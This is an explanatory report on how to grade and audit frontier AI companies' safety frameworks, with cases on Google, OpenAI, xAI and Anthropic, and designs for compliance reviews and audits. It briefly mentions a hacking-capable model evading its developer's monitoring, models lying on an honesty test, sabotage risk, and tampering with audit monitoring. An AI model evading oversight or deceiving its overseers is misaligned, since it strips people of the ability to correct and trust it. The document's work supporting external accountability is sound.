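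The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied. Seven outside experts then graded the domains that matched their expertise. They were Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Robert Trager, Tegan Maharaj, Sharon Li, Sneha Revanur and Yi Zeng.

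The experts used absolute standards, so one company's grade did not depend on how the others did. They chose for themselves how much weight each indicator deserved within a domain. The institute averaged their grades for each domain and then averaged the six domains. The table gives the overall grade and four of the domains:

| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment | Current harms | Governance |
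|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | C+ | B- | B |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C+ | C | C- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | D+ | D- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | C- | D- |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D- | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F |

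The numeric scores are more informative than the letter grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported a C for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But OpenAI scored 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, while Google DeepMind scored 2.01, just above the 2.0 needed for a C. One passage of the index gives OpenAI a C+, although the company's score and the scorecard both indicate a C.

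In several places, the index separates what companies promise from what they do. The risk assessment domain counts only the tests that companies ran on their current flagship models, and the panel found that no company had tested any of those models in a human uplift trial, which compares people working with and without a model's help. In the governance domain, reviewers gave Meta reasonable marks for the quality of its whistleblowing policy but marked it down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which bars someone from criticising the company.

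A company's grade for its framework can also differ from its grade for conduct. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no published framework, yet both earned a C- for current harms, which covers safety benchmarks, user privacy, incidents and military use. Meta earned a C- for its framework and a D- for current harms. A reader therefore cannot infer a company's general safety record from its framework. Frameworks can still be useful, since the current-harms domain largely concerns problems they do not address, such as children's safety.

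Some of the indicators measure neither a framework's text nor the conduct an evaluator needs to assess. One records whether a company answered the institute's survey, and another whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. A company could reject that prohibition and still have excellent safeguards.

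### Where the grades mislead

**The weights given to different criteria can decide which company ranks first.** Anthropic leads OpenAI by one point in the SaferAI study. Almost two points of Anthropic's total come from a single criterion, which rewards having a governing body outside the board. Anthropic scored 75 per cent on that criterion for its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and OpenAI scored zero. If governance did not count, OpenAI would lead Anthropic by about 33 per cent to 29, and G42 would fall from third place to fifth.

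Stelling and colleagues weighted each criterion by how important they thought it was. They respond to the charge of subjectivity by publishing their criteria, weights and reasoning, so that readers can reach different conclusions. This is a good response, and an evaluator should recalculate the scores with weights suited to the decision at hand. The Future of Life Institute lets each expert choose the weights and acknowledges that this makes the grades less consistent. Readers of its index cannot recalculate the grades, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

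**Graders disagree about how companies rank.** Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, but AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by Zach Stein-Perlman, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent. Stelling and colleagues say the two assessments measure different things, because theirs covers only explicit commitments and AI Lab Watch also counts research and system cards.

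That explains less of the difference with the AI Safety Index, whose safety-framework domain uses SaferAI's indicators. The index's panel still put Google DeepMind slightly ahead of Meta. The panel had later evidence, so changes in the companies' texts may explain some of the difference. Differences between the graders presumably explain the rest.

Averages hide this kind of disagreement. A C may mean that every reviewer gave a C, or that half gave a B and half a D. Stelling and colleagues discussed their scores until few disagreements remained, so their final figures don't show how much they first disagreed. Alaga and colleagues, by contrast, call for publishing the spread of grades. The index does describe one dispute, over governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at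 these companies.

**Companies can tailor their frameworks to the rubric.** SaferAI's suggested improvements are as useful to a company that only wants a higher score as to one that wants to manage risk better. Under the study's weights, a company that raised its internal audit score from zero to 90 per cent would gain more than two points overall. It could do that by adding a convincing passage to its framework before hiring any auditors.

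Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI also contributed to G42's framework, which came third and scored 90 per cent for its risk committee, external audits and protection for staff who speak up. A framework written with help from the organisation that grades it is likely to fit the criteria well, though this is not evidence that G42 ignores its promises. Stelling and colleagues accept that public grading may encourage companies to make promises mainly for their reputation, and suggest that penalties such as California's may lead companies to follow their frameworks more closely.

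**A company with a strict framework may still have weak safety practices.** xAI scored 58 per cent for risk culture in the SaferAI study, second only to Anthropic, partly because its framework promises to protect whistleblowers. But the Future of Life Institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. Stelling and colleagues warn that they score whether a commitment exists, not how good it is. A company could score well for defining a threshold even if that threshold was too high to catch a dangerous model.

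**A company may follow good practices that its framework omits.** Anthropic scored zero on searching for unknown risks, although in 2022 it had published research on open-ended attack testing, a method that could reveal them. Stelling and colleagues did not credit practices missing from the framework because they could not tell whether earlier work had continued. Google DeepMind lost marks when it replaced the names of three internal safety councils with "appropriate governance function", though the councils may have kept meeting.

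Stelling and colleagues reply that their criteria cover practices that companies ought to document publicly. This strongly supports using the scores to measure accountability, because outsiders cannot hold a company to a practice it has never promised. There is less support for using them to measure risk, since a filter blocks attacks even if the company never documents it.

The AI Safety Index reduces the problem by drawing on more kinds of evidence, but much of that evidence also comes from the companies. The institute says it has to assume official reports are truthful, and that it cannot assess how much companies invest in protecting their model weights because companies rarely disclose this. Stelling and colleagues conclude that, without independent audits, outsiders cannot tell whether a company does more or less than it has written down.

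## Checking from public evidence whether promises were kept

An outsider without access to a company's records can still compare its promises with what it has published and what others have seen it do. This is enough to check some promises fully, such as a promise to publish test results at launch. Other promises concern private work, and for those the evaluator often has to record that the public evidence is inconclusive.

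### Listing and marking the promises

The evaluator first collects the company's promises, which are usually spread over several documents, including its framework, its pledges to governments and its posts announcing new models. Some companies also have a separate document for their legal duties, such as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which partly overlaps with the Preparedness Framework. Each promise needs its own entry in a list, with its exact wording, the document and the version. A dated copy of each document is also worth saving, because companies remove and replace web pages.

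One sentence can contain several promises. "We will test every major model for biological and cyber risks before launch and publish the results" contains four, because it commits the company to two tests and to publishing the results of each. A company could keep three of these promises and break the fourth.

The next column records when each promise falls due. Some have a date, some depend on an event such as a launch, and some apply all the time, such as a promise to limit access to model weights. If the text gives no deadline, the evaluator can note a delay but cannot call it a breach. Writing down what evidence would show whether each promise was kept, before searching for it, also helps the evaluator avoid accepting whatever turns up.

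Each promise then gets one of five marks:

| Mark | When to use it | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Evidence shows that the company did what it promised, on time | It promised test results at launch and published them that day |
| Broken | The promise fell due and evidence shows that the company did not do it | The results appeared five weeks after launch |
| Not shown | The promise fell due, but public evidence does not settle it | It promised to limit access to its weights and has published nothing about this |
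| Not yet due | The date or triggering event has not arrived | The promise covers models above a threshold, and no model has reached it |
| Rewritten | The company changed or withdrew the promise before it could fall due | It replaced "will test" with "may test" a month before launch |

Untestable promises receive none of the five marks. When a company rewrites a promise, the new wording gets its own row. A promise kept late counts as broken, but its row should state how late it was, so that a three-day delay does not look like a refusal.

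How to interpret a lack of public evidence depends on the promise. If a company promised to publish a report by 1 June and a careful search on 2 June finds nothing, the company has broken its promise. If it promised only to run a test by then, it may have run the test without publishing the results, so the promise is marked "not shown".

The last step is to ask the company and put its answer in the row. An evaluator should check the answer like any other evidence.

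### The White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest public check of this kind. Seven companies signed the eight commitments in July 2023, eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The commitments are broader than a safety framework, but the same method would work for a framework.

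Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own words. The commitment on protecting model weights became three indicators: cybersecurity practices, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. They scored 16 companies on every indicator, giving 480 scores.

They used only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. They supplemented their reading with an AI search tool. Two researchers scored every indicator separately, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76 per cent, and the whole team discussed the rest. A second careful reader would therefore probably dispute many of the scores given by an evaluator working alone.

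The mean score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent and Apple last with 13 per cent. The averages for the eight commitments varied even more:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information with companies and governments | 53% |
| Attack-testing models | 35% |
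| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% |

Wang and colleagues give two average scores for weight protection, 17 per cent in their summary and 22.9 per cent in their results. The difference comes from Palantir, which they list with none of the three points in one place and all three in another. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero.

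A zero in this study means the search did not find enough public documentation to show that the company had met the indicator, so a company can score zero without having broken its promise. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company might protect its model weights well and say little about how, because a description of its defences could help a thief. In the five-mark system, a zero on weight protection counts as "not shown".

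Companies have a partial excuse for disclosing little about how they protect model weights, because the details could help thieves. But Wang and colleagues point out that for each weight-protection indicator, at least one company had published enough to meet it, so the others could probably disclose more safely.

Zero scores for public reporting come closer to showing that a promise was broken. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero for reporting their safety evaluations, which the commitments said reports should include. An evaluator would still have to check whether each company had released a model that its promise covered. The first seven signatories made promises that covered only models more powerful than any that companies had released by July 2023, while later signatories' promises covered models more powerful than their own best. Wang and colleagues scored every company on its flagship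 model.

A score of one can also mislead. Half the companies made no models that produce audio or images, yet they received full marks for labelling such content. It would have been better to leave them out, and the average among the other eight companies was 84 per cent. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a constructive step even when the company did something else that worked against it. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

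They were stricter about companies' own claims of success. Salesforce cited its programme that rewards people for reporting security flaws, but did not say that the programme covered its AI systems, so it got no point.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the largest developers, averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the other ten companies. The members may have done more to keep their promises, or they may simply publish more. It is impossible to tell which from the scores alone.

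### From marks to a range

Suppose 30 of a company's promises have come due. An evaluator finds that the company kept 16 and broke three, but public evidence does not show whether it kept the other 11. The company therefore kept between 53 per cent of the 30 promises (16, if it broke all 11) and 90 per cent (27, if it kept all 11).

The range narrows as more evidence becomes available. If the company lets a reviewer examine six of the 11 promises, and the reviewer finds that it kept five and broke one, the range becomes 70 to 87 per cent. The lower end rises by 17 points without any change in the company's behaviour, so a company with good practices has a reason to disclose them.

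Companies tend to publicise their successes, so they may have kept a smaller share of the promises that outsiders cannot check than of those they can. But security teams also have good reasons to keep sound work secret. Without evidence about which effect is larger, the evaluator should publish the whole range rather than use its midpoint as an estimate.

Wang and colleagues' average of 53 per cent is like the bottom of such a range, although their generous scoring may have raised it. Nobody can calculate the top from their scores, because a zero could mean either that a company broke its promise or that public evidence didn't show whether it kept it.

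The percentages should also appear beside the list. A company that publishes 29 promised documents on time and launches one model without its promised filter has kept 97 per cent of its promises, but the missing filter may matter more than all the documents.

### Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card, its equivalent of a system card. The campaign group PauseAI set out the sequence of events in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini explained that the company considered the release "experimental". Google published a card on 16 April, 22 days after the model. The card did not mention outside testing until 28 April, when Google added a reference to unnamed outside testers.

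That August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the commitments it had made at the Seoul summit. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports Google's reply that it was fulfilling those commitments and that outsiders had tested the model, including the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's body for testing AI. Google also told TIME that it had given the institute the model only after the public release, according to *60 U.K. lawmakers accuse Google of breaking AI safety pledge*, a forum post about the letter.

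The accusation looks different when each promise has its own row:

| Promise made in Seoul | Evidence | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Assess a model's risks before deploying it | Google said it had tested the model internally before release, but published no results at the time | Not shown |
| Consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate" | No event would break this promise | Untestable |
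| Explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments help to assess risks | Google did not answer reporters in April, and named the institute and three other testers in August | Kept after five months, with no deadline in the text |

PauseAI calls the third row an explicit violation because Google stayed silent even when reporters asked. This was a serious failing, since people needed the information while deciding whether to trust the model. But the commitment as PauseAI quotes it sets no deadline, so the case for an outright breach is weaker than PauseAI suggests.

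Google's "experimental" label is a poor defence of the delay, because anyone could use the model for free and the label would not make a dangerous answer less harmful. The lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as the moment when the public gets access, and to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable. If Google did both, the next evaluator could mark these rows "kept" or "broken" on the day of a launch.

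### OpenAI and GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. The company had no definite proof that the model was that capable, but could not rule it out. For models at that level, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) before large-scale use inside the company. The worry is that a model skilled at hacking could get round the systems OpenAI uses to monitor it.

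The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's law by not putting these safeguards in place. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI was "confident" it had complied. The state Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

OpenAI had already defended itself in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which it published with the model. It called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only when a model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI judged that the model had not shown this ability.

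The dispute is about a table in the framework that describes the risk in one column and lists safeguards in another. The risk column includes the words "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", but the entry on misalignment in the safeguards column has no such condition. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

OpenAI's reading has some merit. Safeguards are meant to reduce the risk in the neighbouring column, and that risk partly depends on autonomy. Elsewhere, the framework lists a lack of autonomous capability as one possible argument that a misaligned model is safe. But OpenAI would normally make such an argument in a Safeguards Report, which describes how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains.

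OpenAI weakens its position by conceding that it has no robust test for long-range autonomy and relies on substitutes. It also concedes that it monitors internal use only after the fact, which would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal risks. The Midas Project adds that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

The promise rates as "broken" under its published wording. Under OpenAI's reading, it rates as "not yet due", provided that the substitute tests are right. Neither reading supports "kept". The published wording deserves more weight because it was all readers had to rely on until OpenAI explained its intentions on launch day. Fortune (2026) reports that experts questioned the same safeguard again in July.

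### Disputes about what a promise covers

Even when a framework sets a numerical limit, people can disagree about which models it covers. Gallagher describes several cases in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, which is one of the accusers. In August 2025, xAI published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 per cent.

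xAI replied that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. If the framework in force that day contained no exception for coding models, the mark is "broken", however reasonable an exception might have been. Gallagher argues that it would not have been reasonable, since a dishonest model may be more dangerous when it acts on a user's behalf than when it only talks.

xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49 per cent. That meets the limit, but with so small a margin an evaluator should ask how many times xAI ran the test and how much the score varied.

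In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026, Google updated the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. A Google spokesperson first told the Midas Project that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later said that Google had run additional ones. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been using the new model all along.

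The jump in the score is good evidence that Google's promise had come due. Whether Google kept it depends on the additional evaluations, and without their dates and contents the promise is marked "not shown".

### Anthropic's reports on itself

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy and reported four shortfalls:

1. It finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
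2. It changed the tasks in its autonomy evaluation without updating the policy, which an ambiguous passage could have required.
3. Some evaluations left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as taking the best of several attempts.
4. In one area, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold safety margin that the policy required.

Anthropic judged that all four cases posed minimal risk. The first counts as "broken" because of a three-day delay. Whether the second does depends on how one reads the ambiguous passage. The third and fourth look more serious because weak tests can miss a dangerous ability.

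Outsiders would have had great difficulty finding any of these failures. The report's admissions are credible because a company has little reason to invent embarrassing failures, but the report is much weaker evidence that nothing else went wrong. Evaluators also cannot compare companies by counting reported breaches, because a company that never looks for breaches would rank best.

Anthropic responded to the third failure by starting to track gaps in its testing, and to the other three by changing its policy. It extended the deadline in the first from three months to six, arguing that rushed tests are worse. It also resolved the ambiguity behind the second and acknowledged that its techniques could not yet establish the margin in the fourth. Each change may have been sensible, but changing a rule after missing it makes the next year's record look better whether or not the company's practice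 improves.

### When a company rewrites its promises

The most important amendment so far came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic removed its commitment to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic had never declared that the conditions for a pause had been met, so it did not break the promise, but it also never showed that it would keep it. The mark was therefore "not yet due" until that day and "rewritten" afterwards.

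In its place, according to Williams and Freund, Anthropic publishes risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals, which it does not treat as binding. It also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they are clearly more effective and the costs are comparable. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards, which it could relax if rivals did not adopt similar ones. It now starts from a lower level and adds stricter safeguards if rivals do so or if it has a clear lead.

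The same rewrite made a less noticed change to the policy on automated AI research. The old policy had a threshold for a model that could do all the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, the company had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the main risks from misaligned models and explained how it had reduced them. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the threshold with one that resembles the old policy's next level up, and it no longer commits to writing the affirmative case.

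Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, and Williams and Freund note that the new risk reports may cover some of the same material. Still, Anthropic withdrew the requirement just as it seemed likely to apply, which counts against the change.

On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it would apply to the model. The old standard did not require Anthropic to stop highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new one extended this exception to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor. Readers cannot tell from Anthropic's public summary whether its security would have met the old standard.

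OpenAI dated the second version of its Preparedness Framework 15 April 2025, the day before it released its o3 model. In that version, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk and moved it to other policies. A date alone does not prove that a company changed a rule so that it could release a model. Evaluators can check whether the launch would have complied with the previous version, and the timing matters little if it would have.

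A promise can also include conditions under which the company may relax it. OpenAI may lower its safeguards in an area if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable ones. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer, with information to support that claim.

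Outsiders can check the public acknowledgement and, if OpenAI shares enough information, the comparison with the rival. They can't easily check whether an increase in risk is "meaningful". Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten companies each raise the yearly chance of a catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points. Each company can call its own increase small, even though together they raise the chance by two points.

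Clauses that let a company loosen its restrictions can widen over time. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's first policy allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed it if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

If a company uses such a clause openly and meets its conditions, it has kept its promise as written. The row should still record that users now have less protection than the main promise offered. If the company relaxes its safeguards without the acknowledgement that the clause requires, the promise is marked "broken".

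### The argument over rigid promises

Karnofsky defends the February rewrite by arguing that the old policy put the company at too great a disadvantage if it declared a threshold crossed while competitors carried on. Gallagher quotes him as saying this created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities".

He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements under this pressure. But if he is right about the incentive, a strict promise can make the risk assessments that outsiders depend on less honest, because a company is less likely to admit to a danger if it would then have to stop.

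Williams and Freund reach a similar conclusion by comparing three options for Anthropic. It could keep the commitment and pause, but then it would fall behind. It could keep the commitment and use the clause about rivals to go ahead anyway, which would tempt it to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the commitment openly and offer more transparency in exchange. They prefer the last option, although they think it makes it more likely that a model with unacceptable risks will be deployed.

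Critics answer that nobody can test whether a company follows a rule if the company can change the rule whenever it is about to become a constraint. In 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard such policies once the policies became inconvenient, because investors would not tolerate commitments that reduced returns. Gallagher treats the rewrite as confirmation.

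A company can raise its score on the adherence test by rewriting promises before they fall due. Suppose it makes ten promises, eight easy and two difficult, then keeps the eight and rewrites the other two the day before they fall due. It scores 100 per cent because it kept every promise that fell due. A company that kept the same eight and openly broke the other two would score 80 per cent, although the public got the same protection from both. An evaluator should therefore always publish the number of rewritten promises next to the adherence range.

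Karnofsky's point about pressure is plausible, but it supports moving the decision outside the company's staff at least as well. If staff hesitate to declare a threshold crossed because doing so would hurt their employer, the company could let someone who would not be harmed decide. Anthropic argues that no well-established organisations exist to do broad outside review. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help create such organisations by committing to work with them.

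Anthropic resisted the pressure at least once, when it switched on its stronger biological safeguards in 2025 as a precaution. But those safeguards cost far less than a pause would have, so the episode is weak evidence of how the company would have acted with more at stake.

His defence best supports the view that Anthropic should have written a different policy in the first place. It doesn't help the people who relied on the old policy, and they can reasonably give less weight to the company's next conditional promise.

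### Scoring an amendment

Companies have to be able to amend their frameworks, so "rewritten" should not count as a failure on its own. An evaluator can score each weakened promise on three questions: when the company changed it, what reason it gave, and what it put in its place. One possible scale is:

| | 2 points | 1 point | 0 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Timing** | At least 90 days before any launch or test result that the old rule would have affected | Less notice, but no sign that the rule was about to apply | Just before the rule would have applied, or after the company had missed it |
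| **Reason** | Specific, published with the change, and open to outside checks | Specific, but dependent on facts that only the company knows | None, or too general to check |
| **Replacement** | At least as testable and as protective | Weaker in one of these respects | Weaker in both, or no replacement |

The 90 days are a suggestion. The period should be long enough for outsiders to object before the change affects a launch.

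Three of the changes described above would score as follows. The third is OpenAI's explanation of its framework, which had the same effect as an amendment.

| Change | Timing | Reason | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic doubles the time between evaluations (October 2024) | 0: it had just missed the old deadline | 1: outsiders can't see whether rushing had harmed the tests | 1: as easy to check, but half as frequent |
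| Anthropic removes its pause commitment (February 2026) | 1: one threshold was getting close, but no pause was in sight | 1: outsiders can observe competition, but not the pressure on staff | 1: the reports are easy to check, but nothing in them requires a halt |
| OpenAI adds an autonomy condition (February 2026) | 0: it did so on launch day | 1: outsiders can't check what it originally meant | 0: less protective, and dependent on an ability it cannot robustly test |

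The affirmative case for automated research needs a separate row from the pause commitment, with a zero for timing.

Adding up the points would be a mistake, because the scores measure only how much suspicion an amendment deserves. Anthropic's change to its testing schedule would total two points and the removal of its pause commitment three, although the second change matters far more. A separate column should state in plain words what the public lost, which was more frequent testing in the first case and a promise to pause in the second.

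## Checking from inside the company

Most of the promises that an outsider has to mark "not shown" concern private work, and a reviewer with access inside the company can check many of them. Suppose a company promised to finish its biological tests before launch. An outsider can see only that the system card came out on launch day, but the reviewer can compare the time stamps on the test results with the email that approved the launch, ask the person who sent it what she had read by then, and rerun one of the tests to see whether the score is the same.

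Records, staff and systems each provide evidence that the others lack. Records give dates and names, but only for what somebody wrote down. Staff know about undocumented shortcuts, though they may have reasons to keep quiet. Inspecting the systems shows whether a filter described in the documents is actually running.

### Designing a compliance review

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) sets out the options for a compliance review, in which an independent outside party assesses whether a company has followed its own framework. Such a review does not cover whether the framework is adequate.

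Reviews may improve a company's adherence to its safety framework as well as measure it. Research in other fields has found that employees tend to do better work when they expect an audit, and may tell an auditor about problems they have kept from senior management. This evidence is suggestive, but none of it comes from AI companies.

Choosing the reviewer is awkward, because the firms that know how to run a compliance review know little about frontier AI, and the firms that know frontier AI have never run one. Homewood and colleagues rate six kinds of firm on five criteria. Three of the criteria show the problem:

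| Reviewer | AI expertise | Experience of compliance reviews | Ability to handle sensitive information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC, Deloitte) | Low | High | High |
| AI evaluation firms, such as METR | High | Low | Medium |
| Consulting firms | Low | Low | High |
| AI audit firms | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Security audit firms | Low | Medium | High |
| Law firms | Low | Medium | Medium |

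One remedy is a joint team, such as a Big Four accounting firm with an AI evaluation firm as its subcontractor. One firm should be responsible for the whole review, because firms that share responsibility can blame each other for problems they missed.

What the reviewer gets to see probably matters more than which firm it is. Homewood and colleagues sort the evidence into four tiers. Take the invented promise that the head of safeguards will install a filter before any customer gets access:

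- **Structural evidence**, such as organisation charts, board minutes and signed statements from managers, shows that the company has a head of safeguards and that the filter is her job.
- **Procedural evidence**, such as internal reports and approval emails, shows that she signed off the filter two days before launch.
- **Operational evidence**, such as staff interviews and message threads, reveals that engineers switched the filter off for one large customer who had complained about delays.
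- **Technical evidence**, such as system logs, shows how long it was off and how many requests went through unfiltered.

A reviewer who stopped after the approval emails would mark this promise as kept.

Deeper access also makes leaks more likely. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents at public companies between 2000 and 2020 that originated with a third party. In one case, an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a misconfiguration during a security review and later used it to access data stored by the bank Capital One. Companies can reduce the risk by logging every file a reviewer opens and keeping the most sensitive documents in a reading room. Banks and cloud providers already admit outside security reviewers under similar conditions, so the risk of leaks doesn't justify refusing access.

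The reviewer then needs a way to judge whether the company has kept its promises. The simplest is to grade the company as "compliant", "partially compliant" or "noncompliant" with each statement in the framework, but this leaves a lot to interpretation when the statements are vague. A more exact method is to translate each promise into controls, which are specific procedures or technical measures that either exist or don't. Homewood and colleagues give examples for the objective that a safety case should stay accurate after launch, including two named staff who monitor it, a threat-model review every quarter and a check-in meeting after each release. The reviewer tests a random set of controls for each objective.

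A third method grades the maturity of a company's processes on five levels, from "reactive" to "optimized". Homewood and colleagues think this is probably more than a compliance review needs.

The company, or a firm it hires, usually writes the controls before the review, so the company can choose controls it already meets. For example, it could pass by naming two monitors and holding a quarterly meeting, even if its safety case had been wrong for months. The reviewer should therefore first check that the controls, taken together, would fulfil the promise.

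Homewood and colleagues combine these choices into three designs:

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four firm | Big Four firm with an AI evaluation firm | Big Four firm with specialists in several fields |
| Evidence | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | All four tiers |
| Method | Grade the framework's own wording | A short list of controls | A full list of controls |
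| Publication | The fact that a review took place | The overall result, with a summary for customers, industry bodies and governments | A summary, with detailed results for the same groups |
| Response to failures | No delay to any launch or training run | Delay certain actions until the company complies in a few key areas | The same, with more key areas |
| Timing | No fixed schedule | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

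They consider the first two designs feasible for a leading company that has never had a review. But the minimalist one would tell an outsider almost nothing. An accounting firm would read charts and board minutes, and the company would announce that a review had happened without having to change anything. The company could also schedule the review for a month when it expected to do well. An evaluator who learns only that such a review took place should not change any of the company's marks.

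The middle design is a reasonable minimum for judging adherence, as long as the company publishes the result even when it is bad. Yearly reviews seem slow for an industry where a framework can change several times between them.

### Why launches cannot be sampled

Auditors seldom read everything. They draw a random sample and work out what a clean result allows them to conclude. If a company breaks its rules in a share *p* of its decisions, the chance that *n* decisions drawn at random are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives the 95 per cent upper limit on the breach rate:

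upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

An auditor who checks 60 decisions and finds no breach can say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the company breaks its rules in fewer than about 5 per cent of decisions (1 − 0.05^(1/60)). If the auditor finds no breach among 30 decisions, that limit is 9.5 per cent, and lowering it to 1 per cent takes about 300 decisions without a breach.

Checking a sample works well for records that a company produces in bulk, such as requests for access to model weights or exemptions from the filters. If the company granted 5,000 exemptions last year, checking 300 of them takes modest effort and gives a useful answer.

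A company with ten launches a year does not have 60 decisions to sample. If an auditor finds no violations in ten launches and treats them as a sample of how the company generally behaves, the auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the violation rate is below about 26 per cent. That gives little assurance about the next launch.

Checking only some of the ten launches is less reliable than checking all of them. If three of the ten broke the rules, an auditor who picked five at random would find no breach about 8 per cent of the time, because 21 of the 252 possible selections avoid all three. That is more than 5 per cent, so an auditor who finds no breach in five launches cannot rule out three breaches with 95 per cent confidence. Even an auditor who checked nine launches at random would miss a single breach one time in ten.

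The auditor therefore has to trace all ten launches from the capability tests through the threshold decision, the safeguards and the final approval to the first customer's access. Ten files are few enough to check in full, and an average would be the wrong measure anyway, because one launch without its safeguards could do more harm than the other nine could make up for.

To trace every launch, an auditor also needs a complete list of launches. The company might leave out a model that only its staff use, or a version it built for one customer. The auditor can check the list against records the company keeps for other reasons, such as bills and logs of computing use.

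### How much confidence an audit supports

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits that are broader than a compliance review. Auditors would verify a company's claims about safety and security, and judge its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Such an audit covers adherence and part of adequacy.

They define four AI Assurance Levels, which state how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve:

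| Level | Length | Main access | What the auditor can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with some internal information | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the models' internals, decision records, staff in several departments | Problems in areas not sampled; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
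| 3, high | Several years | All models, and authority to examine any decision | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, inspections at short notice, several independent teams | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

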